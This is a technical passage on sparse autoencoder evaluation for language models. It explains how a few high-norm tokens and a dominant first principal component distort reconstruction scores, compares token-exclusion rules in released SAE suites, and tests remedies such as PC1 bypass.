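With the penalty, however, the number of partly aligned latents in GPT-2 rose from 65 to about 1,300, and 72% of those recurred across training runs. The simple theory predicts that one aligned latent would replace the tiles. Instead, the penalty seems to make different runs divide PC1 among multiple latents in similar ways.

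Another test started training with one latent already pointing along PC1. The median number of tiles in GPT-2 fell from 65 to one, and 68% of the top 50 recurred. But reconstruction outside PC1 got worse, with the unexplained share of that variance rising from 14.9% to 16.5%, and about a quarter fewer latents were in use.

Unstable tiles also cause trouble for anyone who picks the most important latents to interpret. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each latent in words and another use the description to predict where the latent would be active. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the 100 most important latents in Pythia-1.4B scored 0.55, compared with 0.77 for 100 random ones. When the two models swapped roles, the gap was smaller, at 0.67 against 0.73.

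### Latents for the first token

Some dictionaries contain a recognisable first-token latent. Gao and colleagues examined the most frequently active latents in a range of SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and the third most frequent was always a latent for the first position. Its most common activations were between 14.6 and 14.8, and these large values always occurred at the first token.

The latent was active on about 30% of all tokens, though, far more than the first position could account for. At the other tokens it activated much more weakly, in no pattern that Gao and colleagues could interpret. They suspect interference, meaning that ordinary vectors happen to overlap slightly with the first-token direction. A researcher looking at random examples of this latent would mostly see noise, and would need the strongest activations to recognise what it does.

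The first-token latent is compatible with tiling. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries, one or two latents with an alignment of at least 0.3 nearly always recurred, alongside about 65 tiles that almost never did. A dedicated latent can reproduce most of the large component while the other active latents split the remainder differently each time.

Gao and colleagues also found that the first-token latent always had a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction. They regard the partner as a training failure that cancels unwanted activity in the first latent. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, interpret such pairs differently. Activation strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs two opposite latents to represent a direction along which vectors vary both ways. They found many such pairs among the latents active on more than 10% of tokens.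 When they removed the space spanned by those frequent latents from the model's vectors and trained a new SAE, almost no frequent latents appeared. If the pairs were only a training failure, new ones should have formed elsewhere.

In SAEs from the Gemma Scope release, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that one pair of opposite latents consistently reconstructs most of PC1, and that changing the L0 or the dictionary size neither removes such latents nor adds many more. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of a leading direction with two latents rather than dozens. This result may not extend to massive activations, because Gemma Scope leaves out BOS, the token that accounts for most of Gemma's PC1 variance.

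### How much the model needs the large component

Delisle and Tan tested the importance of PC1 without using an SAE. At the middle layer, they replaced every vector's PC1 component with its average over all tokens, which removes only the variation along PC1. In a second version, they used the average for the token's own position, so the first token kept its typical large value. The table gives the model's loss in each case, with a random direction as a control.

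| Model | Unchanged | PC1 set to overall average | PC1 set to average at same position | Random direction set to overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 | 2.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |

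Removing the variation increases the loss by 2.0 in Llama, more than 20 times the delta loss of an SAE at the same layer (0.09), and by 5.9 in Qwen, about 50 times (0.12). Splicing in these SAEs would therefore be far more harmful if they didn't reproduce PC1 almost exactly. Their delta loss comes from errors outside PC1, and some of those errors exist only because the SAE also has to reconstruct PC1. In Qwen, the delta loss falls by 44% when the SAE doesn't have to do this.

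In Llama, GPT-2 and Gemma, using the average at the same position fully or almost fully restores the loss, so the large component there is effectively constant, as it is in LLaMA2-7B.

In Qwen, the same replacement recovers only about two thirds of the damage. Qwen also has high-norm tokens after the first position, and their positions vary from text to text. At position 20, for example, the average over texts is moderate, but the actual value is very large in a few texts and small in the rest. The Pythia models also have later high-norm tokens, and the replacement recovers about three quarters of the damage in Pythia-1.4B and one quarter in Pythia-6.9B. A dictionary for these models has to identify which tokens are high-norm in each text, so a fixed correction at the first position would not be enough.

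## How do a few high-norm tokens distort an average score?

A token whose activation norm is 30 times that of its neighbours contributes 900 times as much to the denominator of a pooled score. Dictionaries often miss only a tiny fraction of such a token's squared norm, so the score can make the reconstruction of ordinary tokens look far better than it is.

Suppose a context has 128 tokens, and the score is the total squared error divided by the total squared length. The first vector has length 30 and the other 127 have length 1. A dictionary misses 0.1% of the squared length of the first vector and 20% of the squared length of each of the others. Then

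pooled error = (900 × 0.001 + 127 × 0.2) / (900 + 127) = 26.3 / 1,027 ≈ 2.6%

The error is 20% at 127 of the 128 positions, but the average score is 2.6%. This is because the first token accounts for 88% of the score's denominator and only 3% of its numerator.

The score also depends on context length. With the same error on every token, it would be 10.7% for 1,024 tokens and 13.9% for 2,048 tokens.

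Averaging the 128 separate ratios would give 19.8%, which describes the ordinary tokens much better. But if we divide each error by the token's squared distance from the mean, as in FVU, the denominator is near zero for a token very close to the mean, and that token's ratio can dominate the average.

A high-norm token can also make improvements on other tokens hard to see in the score. If the dictionary missed 10% of the first vector's squared length, the pooled error would be 11.2%, and 78% of the total error would come from that token. Halving the error on all the other tokens would lower the pooled error only to 10.0%.

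### A failure on the longest quarter

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, report a pooled score that seems to hide a very large failure on high-norm tokens. They trained SAEs on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, some with the standard encoder and some with an encoder that depends mostly on the angle between a latent's direction and the input. Both kinds explained about 77% of the variance across all tokens. They then split the tokens into quarters by norm. The two kinds matched on the three lower quarters, but on the highest quarter the fraction of variance explained was −184 for the standard SAE and 0.33 for one of the angle-based SAEs. A value of −184 means the squared error was 185 times the variance within that quarter.

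Their explanation is that tokens in the longest quarter vary little among themselves compared with the whole dataset, so an error can be huge relative to the quarter's own variance and still add little to the pooled score. That can happen, but it doesn't fit another number they report. On the longest quarter, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs, so the error must be at least 8.5 times as long as the input, and its squared length at least about 72 times the input's. Even if the other three quarters had no error, the average squared error over all tokens would be about 18 times the typical squared length in the longest quarter. The variance of the whole dataset can't be larger than that squared length, so the pooled FVU should be at least about 18, but the reported value is 0.23.

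Naihin and Stambler may have calculated the pooled and quarterly scores on different tokens, or averaged them differently. Their result is a good reason to check scores by token length, but I would not use it to estimate how much a pooled score can hide.

### From a long token to a dominant direction

High-norm tokens have nearly parallel vectors, so their effect on a score can be separated by direction. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one long vector is enough to create a dominant direction. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the fraction of R that lies along the first vector's direction. Then

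share of total squared length on the leading direction ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

This holds because the first vector's own direction captures all of M and a fraction α of R, and the leading direction must capture at least as much as any other. In the example above, M is 900 and R is 127, so the leading direction captures at least 88% of the total even if α is zero. With 2,048 tokens, the guaranteed share falls to 31%.

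In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the measured values nearly equal this lower bound. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested whether the long vector causes the dominance by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the BOS token in Llama 3 8B. The BOS vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the activations in later layers were no longer concentrated in one direction.

The theorem applies to raw vectors, whereas FVU and PC1 use vectors with the mean subtracted, but the same reasoning carries over.

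### Splitting FVU into two parts

Delisle and Tan use PC1 to divide FVU into two parts. The error vector x − x̂ has one component along PC1 and another perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the error is the sum of the squared lengths of these components. The same is true of x − x̄, whose average squared length is the variance. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, then

total FVU = w₁ × FVU on PC1 + (1 − w₁) × content FVU

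where *content FVU* is the squared error outside PC1 divided by the variance outside PC1. Almost none of the error in their SAEs lies along PC1, so dropping the first term gives

content FVU / total FVU ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

The measured ratios agree with this approximation to within 0.2%.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 99.89%, so only 0.11% of the variance lies outside PC1. The SAE leaves 33.0% of that remainder unexplained, which is 0.04% of the total variance, so it scores 99.96% variance explained. A reconstruction made of only the mean and the exact PC1 component would explain 99.89%.

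The table gives results for six of the nine models that Delisle and Tan tested this way, with 64 active latents per token. They measured delta loss on a separate set of texts.

| Model | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 | 0.089 |
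| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 | 0.080 |

Of the nine models, Qwen has the lowest total FVU and the highest content FVU. Gemma-2-9B has the highest total FVU, 180 times Qwen's, but also the lowest delta loss, so total FVU is close to useless for comparing these models. Content FVU doesn't predict delta loss well across models either, since Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU and the second highest delta loss.

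Comparisons between dictionaries for the same activations are much safer, because the ratio 1/(1 − w₁) depends only on the activations and is the same for every dictionary that reconstructs PC1 almost exactly. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 0.5, 1 and 2 times the usual number of latents. Total FVU was 0.0080, 0.0068 and 0.0059, and content FVU was 0.176, 0.149 and 0.131. The ratio was 22 in all three cases, so both scores show the same relative improvement. Problems arise when w₁ changes, as it does between models, layers, context lengths or token selections.

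### Released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan then calculated both scores for dictionaries that other groups had released:

| Release | Median ratio of content to total FVU |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 (tested on Gemma-3-1B) | 2.1 |
| SAE for Pythia-160M | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02–1.05 |

Llama Scope is a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Another set, Qwen Scope, has a median ratio of about 99 when the evaluation includes the extreme vectors that its developers excluded from training.

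The low ratios come largely from preprocessing. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the evaluation leaves out start (BOS), end and padding tokens, following the releases' conventions. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of PC1's dominance comes from BOS, so excluding BOS removes most of the distortion in the score. The ratio doesn't measure how well these dictionaries would reconstruct BOS.

OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs keep the first token but rescale every vector to length 1, and the score uses the rescaled vectors. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so if one token in a hundred is that far from all the others, it adds only about 0.04 to the variance. Before rescaling, that token could supply nearly all of the variance. For the same GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled vectors and 10.9 on the original ones. Rescaling evens out the weights in the score, but a low error after rescaling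 can still come with a large effect on the model's prediction, as the first-token losses in GPT-2 show.

Excluding special tokens isn't always enough. Gemma Scope 2's evaluation also excludes them, but its median ratio is still 2.1, which implies that about half of the remaining variance lies along PC1. Delisle and Tan don't establish whether that variance comes from other high-norm tokens or from a direction along which ordinary tokens vary.

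The ratio for the original Gemma Scope also varies between layers, which the median does not show. It is close to 1.05 at the early and late layers tested, but 1.25 at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 1.56 at the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. One SAE at the Gemma-2-9B middle layer has a total FVU of 0.18 and a content FVU of 0.28. All four SAEs tested at that layer have the same ratio despite large differences in width and L0, as expected if the ratio depends only on the activations.

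Pythia's ratio of 1.49 isn't comparable with the others because Delisle and Tan used contexts of 2,049 tokens for Pythia and 128 tokens for the other releases. At 128 tokens, the same Pythia SAE has a ratio of 8.07, far higher than any in the table.

### A false effect of context length

The Pythia-160M SAE shows how pooled scores can create a trend that isn't there in the reconstruction of ordinary content. It has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active on each token, and reads the output of layer 6. Delisle and Tan evaluated it on about 100,000 tokens at each of three context lengths:

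| Context length | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 | 8.07 |
| 512 | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 | 2.99 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 | 1.49 |

Total FVU rises fivefold between 128 and 2,049 tokens, but content FVU falls by 8%. Someone who saw only total FVU would reasonably conclude that the SAE does much worse on long texts.

This happens because high-norm tokens make up a smaller share of longer contexts. If contexts of every length have about the same number of these tokens, the variance they add along PC1 should be inversely proportional to context length, while the variance outside PC1 should stay roughly constant. The ratio of the two, w₁/(1 − w₁), should then fall by a factor of four each time the context becomes four times as long. The observed ratio falls from 7.1 to 2.0 and then to 0.49, by factors of 3.5 and 4.0.

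Even without the first position, total FVU rises from 0.040 at 128 tokens to 0.086 at 512, while content FVU falls slightly, from 0.203 to 0.191. Pythia-160M has other high-norm tokens later in the text, and they too make up a smaller share of longer contexts.

The two shorter lengths use separate chunks of text, while the longest uses documents joined with end-of-sequence markers. Leaving those markers out changes total FVU only from 0.119 to 0.122, so the markers can't explain the increase.

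The fall in content FVU doesn't prove that later tokens are easier to reconstruct. Content FVU is a ratio, so it can fall while the absolute error grows, if the variance outside PC1 grows faster. Each figure is also an average over all positions in its contexts.

### What content FVU can't separate

Removing the PC1 component removes error along only one direction, so the high-norm tokens' other errors stay in the score. Based on the errors that Delisle and Tan give for each group of tokens, high-norm tokens account for about 26% of the squared error outside PC1 in Qwen, although they are less than 2% of the tokens. In GPT-2 they account for only 0.6%. Qwen's content FVU of about one third therefore partly reflects how badly the SAE reconstructs a small group of tokens. On ordinary tokens alone, the content FVU is 0.278.

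Leaving out the high-norm tokens isn't enough either. On the same ordinary tokens, Qwen's *total* FVU is only 0.014, about 20 times lower than its content FVU. The likely cause is the shift of about 280 units between the ordinary tokens and the overall mean. The formula counts the square of this shift, about 78,000, as variance that the SAE has explained, whereas the variance outside PC1 is roughly 4,200. These figures predict a ratio of about 20, close to the measured one. Recalculating the mean from the ordinary tokens should remove most of this effect.

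Content FVU also can't show whether error depends on position. A dictionary with 10% error in the first half of every context and 30% in the second could have the same content FVU as one with 20% error throughout. Position-by-position FVU would differ between the two, but it has its own problem when high-norm tokens occur after the first position.

Suppose the first full stop of each text becomes a high-norm token, as it does in LLaMA2-7B. In a made-up dataset, 5% of texts have their first full stop at position 10, and 0.1% have it at position 200. With the lengths and errors from the first example, the score would be 0.5% at position 10 and 10.6% at position 200. The dictionary's error is 20% on every ordinary token at both positions, so the score rises only because of where the full stops fall.

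Calculating content FVU separately at each position would avoid most of this false rise. In a model like Qwen, where high-norm tokens also have large errors outside PC1, those tokens would still need separate scores.

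## Which tokens are left out of training and evaluation, and what does that cost?

Developers usually leave high-norm tokens out when they train a dictionary and when they score it. In most of the models tested, leaving them out of training barely changes how well the dictionary reconstructs ordinary tokens. But the dictionary reconstructs the excluded tokens very badly, and splicing it in at every token damages the model's predictions much more than splicing in a dictionary trained on all tokens.

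### Three rules for choosing the tokens

A developer can exclude tokens by type, by position or by norm. A rule by type drops special tokens such as BOS wherever they occur. A rule by position drops the first token of each context, whatever it is. A rule by norm drops every token whose activation norm exceeds a cutoff, usually a multiple of the median norm. All three rules remove the same tokens if every text starts with BOS and no other token has a high norm, which is nearly true of Llama-3.1-8B.

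Excluding special tokens by type has no effect for GPT-2, whose tokenizer adds no BOS token by default, so the high-norm token is whichever token comes first. It has little effect for Pythia-160M. When Delisle and Tan dropped the 22 end-of-sequence markers from 100,000 tokens of joined documents, the first principal component's share of the variance fell only from 33.0% to 31.6%.

Excluding tokens by position solves the problem in GPT-2, but it misses the later high-norm tokens in Pythia and Qwen. In 512-token contexts, dropping the first position lowers PC1's share in Pythia-160M from 66.6% to 55.0%. It also requires knowing where the text starts, which is easy to get wrong when software pads short texts on the left.

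A norm filter selects high-norm tokens at any position. With Delisle and Tan's cutoffs, it selects 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2 (roughly one per text), 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. However, researchers have to choose the cutoff, and the tokens selected depend on the layer. The first token has an ordinary norm until an early layer adds its massive activations, so a norm filter keeps it at the first layers and drops it at the middle ones. A researcher who traces a computation through several layers would then use dictionaries trained on different sets of tokens.

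### What developers leave out

Lieberum and colleagues excluded three types of token, BOS, end-of-sequence and padding, when they trained the Gemma Scope SAEs. They also excluded these tokens when averaging FVU and delta loss and when counting how often each latent is active. They left them out of their curves of error by position as well, so the low error at the start of those curves can't come from an easily reconstructed BOS token.

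Lieberum and colleagues also trained some SAEs for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, using the same documents with chat formatting added. They placed each document between the tokens that open a user's message and those that open the model's reply. They trained on every position except the opening prefix, which they excluded because its tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document.

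McDougall and colleagues say they largely kept this training method for Gemma Scope 2, and they describe only their changes, which implies that they excluded the same tokens from training. Their evaluation drops start, end and padding tokens. They fine-tuned the SAEs for instruction-tuned models on user prompts from public datasets and replies generated by Gemma 3, but they don't say whether the training tokens included the chat prefix. According to Delisle and Tan, Llama Scope also excludes start, end and padding tokens.

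For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained TopK SAEs on every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models after removing activations with "extremely large" norms to stabilise the reconstruction objective. The report gives no cutoff. According to the report, the outliers are most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a sequence. Qwen's tokenizers don't add a BOS token, so the rule used for Gemma Scope would have missed these outliers.

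Not everyone excludes high-norm tokens. Gao and colleagues kept the first token, and Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs leave out only padding.

### The case for exclusion

Padding contains no text, so leaving it out needs no justification. The main argument for leaving out BOS is that its vector at a given layer is the same in every text, so a single stored vector describes it better than any set of latents could.

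High-norm tokens also dominate the loss early in training. At that point the dictionary can reconstruct very little, so the squared error is close to the variance, and in GPT-2 well over 90% of the variance comes from the first token.

They can also upset the balance between error and sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues divide all vectors by a constant that makes the mean squared length 1, so that the same penalty weight λ works at different layers. If someone did this with GPT-2's centred vectors and included the first token, the variation outside PC1 would shrink to about 0.03. An extra latent on an ordinary token would then reduce the scaled error by about a thirtieth as much as if that variation had been scaled to 1, but the penalty for activating it would be the same, so the SAE would leave many more latents off. The right λ would also change from layer to layer with the size of the massive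 activations, which the scaling is meant to prevent.

And many users don't need these tokens. People mostly read latents to find out how a model represents some text, and BOS comes before the text. In one application, *Qwen-Scope* compares benchmarks by the latents active on the last token of each question, so the first token's latents never matter. Steering is another safe case. It changes a vector h to

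h′ = h + αd

where d is a latent's direction and α sets the strength. The original vector stays in place, so the SAE's reconstruction error never enters the model.

These arguments are weaker when the high-norm token is a word or a full stop, as in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, because a dictionary that excludes it omits part of the text.

### Training without high-norm tokens

Delisle and Tan tested the norm rule by training TopK SAEs without the vectors whose centred length was more than ten times the median, and comparing them with standard SAEs trained on all the vectors. Both kinds had 64 active latents. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the standard SAE first and the filtered one second. "Ordinary tokens" are those below the cutoff.

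| Model | FVU, ordinary tokens | FVU, all tokens | Loss when spliced at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0944 → 0.0930 | 0.0043 → 3.53 | 4.11 → 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1287 → 0.1282 | 0.0091 → 0.080 | 3.20 → 3.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.1739 → 0.1716 | 0.044 → 6.44 | 3.04 → 3.77 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0135 → 0.0167 | 0.0004 → 0.315 | 2.50 → 2.87 |

On ordinary tokens, filtering reduces the error by 1.5% in GPT-2, 1.4% in Gemma and 0.4% in Pythia. These small gains are unsurprising. Only about 2% of the latents in use in GPT-2 are even slightly aligned with PC1, so the high-norm tokens take up few latents that other tokens could use.

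In Qwen, filtering raises the error on ordinary tokens by 23%. Centring may be part of the cause. If Delisle and Tan didn't recalculate the mean after filtering, the filtered SAE still had to correct for the shift that high-norm tokens cause in Qwen's mean. But the standard SAE had to do the same, so this can't fully explain the increase. A run that used the mean of the remaining tokens would show whether filtering itself raises the error in Qwen.

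### How the filtered SAEs fail

An FVU of 3.53 means that the filtered GPT-2 SAE does much worse than always outputting the mean. Once the active latents are chosen, its encoder is linear, so a vector about 40 times longer than those seen in training produces activations about 40 times larger. The SAE never learned which latents to use for such a vector, or how to make their unwanted components cancel, so its output is very long and can point largely in the wrong direction.

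Splitting the error along PC1 shows that the four models fail in different ways. From the total and content FVU that Delisle and Tan report, the remaining error along PC1 can be calculated:

| Model | FVU on PC1, filtered SAE | Share of squared error outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.1 | 69% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.3 | 84% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.004 | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.004 | 99% |

The filtered SAE reproduces none of the large component in GPT-2 and Gemma. In Pythia and Qwen, it reproduces that component almost exactly, and nearly all the error is in other directions. It isn't clear why an SAE trained without these tokens reproduces the component along PC1 in two models but not in the other two.

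The losses fit this division. Filtering adds 1.21 to the loss in GPT-2 and 0.73 in Gemma, but only 0.31 in Pythia and 0.36 in Qwen. Qwen is the strongest evidence, because removing the variation along PC1 from its activations raises the loss by 5.9. If the filtered SAE had also lost PC1 in Qwen, the increase would almost certainly have been much larger than 0.36.

Even the smaller increases are large compared with the standard SAE's delta loss, which was measured on other texts. Filtering adds about three times that much loss in Pythia and Qwen, eight times in Gemma and fifteen times in GPT-2.

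Most of GPT-2's extra loss must fall on tokens after the first. The texts have about 69 predictions each, so if the damage affected only the first prediction, its loss would have to rise by more than 80. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. Loss rises on the later tokens because the bad reconstruction removes their attention sink.

Delisle and Tan also trained GPT-2 SAEs without the first position, then ranked the latents by importance over all positions, including the first. On average, 40% of the 50 most important latents recurred in another training run, compared with 70% for standard SAEs trained on all positions but ranked without the first. A likely reason is that the SAEs trained without first tokens still had to reconstruct them during the ranking. Some latents would then rank highly only because they happened to be active on a vector unlike any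 in training.

### Putting the outliers back into Qwen-Scope

*Qwen-Scope* doesn't give its cutoff, so Delisle and Tan scored its SAEs for Qwen3-8B with cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. The table shows results for the SAEs with 50 active latents.

| Layer | Tokens scored | Removed | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | all | none | 1.02 | 178 |
| 7 | below any of the three cutoffs | 0.80% | 0.240 | 0.247 |
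| 18 | all | none | 0.225 | 20.8 |
| 18 | below any of the three cutoffs | 0.82% | 0.329 | 0.337 |
| 30 | all | none | 0.074 | 0.295 |
| 30 | below 5 times the median | 0.82% | 0.284 | 0.308 |
| 30 | below 20 times the median | 0.00% | 0.074 | 0.295 |

The contexts were 128 tokens long, so one token per context would be 0.78% of all tokens. Nearly all the removed vectors therefore probably come from first tokens, as the Qwen team's description suggests.

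At layer 7, removing the outliers, which are fewer than 1% of tokens, changes both the SAEs' scores and their ranking. On all tokens, the SAE with 100 active latents has a total FVU of 1.10 and the SAE with 50 has 1.02, both worse than guessing the mean. Without the outliers, these fall to an unremarkable 0.208 and 0.240, so the SAE with 100 active latents is better on ordinary tokens.

The outliers have the opposite effect at layer 18, where including them makes the score look better. They supply about 99% of the variance, so the total FVU of 0.225 mostly measures how well the SAE extrapolates to them. The SAE captures a little under 80% of their squared distance from the mean. The ordinary tokens, with an FVU of 0.329, barely affect the total. The problem is visible in the content FVU, which is 20.8.

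So a total FVU that includes tokens the dictionary was not trained on can be higher or lower than the FVU on ordinary tokens, depending on how the dictionary extrapolates.

The cutoff matters at layer 30, where the first tokens' vectors seem to be 10 to 20 times as long as the median vector, so a cutoff of 20 removes almost nothing. Content FVU is about the same with and without the first tokens, so the SAE does not reconstruct them unusually badly. The simplest explanation is that the Qwen team's filter removed the first tokens at layers 7 and 18 but kept them at layer 30, so the layer 30 SAE learned to reconstruct them. If so, SAEs from the same release differ in whether they can reconstruct the first token well, and a user would have to test each layer to find out.

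### Passing excluded tokens through

If a dictionary was not trained on some tokens, the sensible way to splice it in is to leave those tokens' vectors unchanged:

new xₜ = xₜ if token t is excluded

new xₜ = x̂ₜ otherwise

Later tokens can then still use the attention sink, and the delta loss measures only the reconstructions that the dictionary is meant to provide.

This is different from dropping excluded tokens when averaging the loss. Evaluators have to choose which vectors to replace and, separately, which predictions to count. If they replace the BOS vector with a bad reconstruction and ignore only the loss at BOS, the error still affects every later token that attends to BOS.

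Published descriptions usually cover only which tokens were left out of the results. Lieberum and colleagues, and later McDougall and colleagues, report masking special tokens when aggregating results, but neither paper says whether the BOS vector itself was replaced during splicing. The training section of *Qwen-Scope* describes the filter but not what a user should do with a filtered token later. Delisle and Tan measured losses for filtered SAEs by splicing at every token, and they don't report losses with the high-norm tokens left unchanged.

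In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues saw signs that delta loss is slightly lower over the first few tokens than later on, particularly in the residual stream. If BOS were badly reconstructed, one would expect higher loss on those tokens, because they have little else to attend to. This indirectly suggests that they passed the original BOS activation through, but they describe the measurements as very noisy. An explicit statement in the paper or the evaluation code itself would be much better evidence.

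The missing comparison is one that splices in a filtered SAE but leaves the activations of excluded tokens unchanged. In GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, filtered SAEs are slightly more accurate than standard ones on ordinary tokens, so their loss in this comparison should be about the same or a little lower. The loss increases of 0.3 to 1.2 would then come from applying filtered SAEs to the tokens excluded from their training, rather than from filtering itself. In Qwen, where filtering also worsens the error on ordinary tokens, some of the increase might remain.

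Passing tokens through is equivalent to adding an error node for their whole reconstruction error, so the explanation does not cover those tokens. This matters little for BOS, whose vector is constant, but more in Qwen-2.5-7B, where an explanation would leave out what determines which later tokens have high norms.

Excluding more tokens can also make the same dictionary look better, because delta loss would be zero if every token were left unchanged. Two delta losses are comparable only if both evaluations left the same tokens unchanged and counted the same predictions. A report therefore needs to state the exclusion rule, any cutoff, the percentage of tokens the rule removes at each layer, and whether splicing replaced them. If the rule uses norms, it is safest to measure them in the unmodified model, because a dictionary spliced in at an earlier layer could push a vector's norm across the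 cutoff.

The same care is needed when latents are used without splicing. For example, Delisle and Tan's text classifiers use each latent's average strength over up to 64 tokens. Suppose a latent from a filtered SAE is averaged this way and has a strength of 40 on the first token and 1 on the other 63. The first token then contributes 39% of the average. If the latent is inactive on the other 63, the first token contributes the entire average. Averages over a text should therefore leave out the tokens that the dictionary's training left out.

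## Can high-norm tokens be kept without letting them dominate?

Yes, and the most reliable method tested so far is to subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the dictionary on the rest, and add the component back afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B this cuts the error outside PC1 by a third. In the other models it cuts that error by 5% at most, but in most of them it also makes the most important latents far more reproducible. Other methods rescale the activations, change the training loss, or store a fixed vector for each vocabulary token. Some work well in one model and badly in another.

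### Scaling every vector to the same length

Gao and colleagues subtract from each vector the average of its own entries, and then divide it by its length. If m is that average, s is the length after the subtraction and **1** is a vector of ones, the SAE receives

y = (x − m**1**) / s

and its output ŷ becomes a reconstruction of the original vector through

x̂ = sŷ + m**1**

Undoing the scaling therefore requires two numbers per token, m and s, both taken from the original activation. Delisle and Tan call this coordinate normalisation. They also tested a simpler version, which divides each centred vector by its length and needs only one stored number.

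In GPT-2, splicing in either version raised the average loss from 4.114 to 4.129. This small increase could come from a large increase at one position. Each text has only about 70 predictions, so if the whole increase fell on the first one, its loss would rise by about 1. That would fit the high first-position losses that Gao and colleagues found in the same model with SAEs trained on rescaled vectors.

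The damage was larger in Qwen, where coordinate normalisation raised the loss from 2.505 to 2.656 and content FVU from 0.323 to 0.474. After centring, Qwen's high-norm vectors are roughly 50 times as long as ordinary ones, so scaling reduces the relative weight of their errors by a factor of about 2,700. The standard SAE already makes large errors on these tokens, and the errors probably grew when training gave them so little weight. Measuring the error on ordinary tokens alone would test this, but Delisle and Tan report that figure only for other methods.

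### Removing PC1 and adding it back

Delisle and Tan call their own method *PC1 bypass*. They calculate the mean vector μ and the PC1 direction v from training activations. For each token, they then measure how far its activation lies along PC1,

a = v · (x − μ)

and reconstruct the activation as

x̂ = μ + av + SAE(x − μ − av)

The SAE doesn't receive the large PC1 component, but the later layers still do, and their attention sinks depend on it. The decoder can still write a little along PC1, so the reconstruction along that direction is not quite exact.

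The table compares standard SAEs with bypass SAEs, each with 64 active latents. "Recurrence" is the share of the 50 most important latents that have a match in another training run.

| Model | Content FVU | Delta loss | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 → 0.137 | 0.081 → 0.074 | 5.5% → 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.227 → 0.223 | 0.108 → 0.097 | 6% → 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.255 → 0.243 | 0.089 → 0.086 | 39.5% → 94.5% |
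| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.330 → 0.218 | 0.115 → 0.065 | 6% → 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.208 → 0.206 | 0.089 → 0.084 | 87% → 93.5% |

Two thirds of Qwen's improvement comes from high-norm tokens, whose squared error outside PC1 falls from about 21,000 to 2,500. Error on ordinary tokens falls too, by 15%. This supports the idea that Qwen's standard SAE uses latents to correct the roughly 280-unit shift that high-norm tokens cause in the mean. The shift lies along PC1, so bypass removes it.

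The coefficient a is an extra number, so a bypass SAE with 64 latents uses 65 numbers per token. For a fairer comparison, Delisle and Tan trained bypass SAEs with 63 latents. These kept 99% of the reduction in content error in Qwen, and between 68% and 80% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B.

At this equal budget, bypass also compares well with filtering, which leaves high-norm tokens out of training. On ordinary tokens, the two methods have almost the same content FVU in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, but in Qwen the bypass SAE has an FVU of 0.236 and the filtered SAE 0.343. The bypass SAE also reconstructs the high-norm tokens, which the filtered SAE fails to do.

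Bypass copies a from the model, so no latent explains it, and bypass acts like an error node restricted to one direction. This drawback matters most in models such as Qwen, where a also distinguishes the later high-norm tokens from ordinary ones.

Bypass is only worth using where PC1 dominates the variance. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 explains 11% of the variance, recurrence was 96% without bypass and 92% with it. Removing more components than PC1 doesn't seem to help. In Pythia-160M, recurrence rose from 4% to 86% when Delisle and Tan removed PC1, and stayed between 74% and 90% when they removed between two and fifty components.

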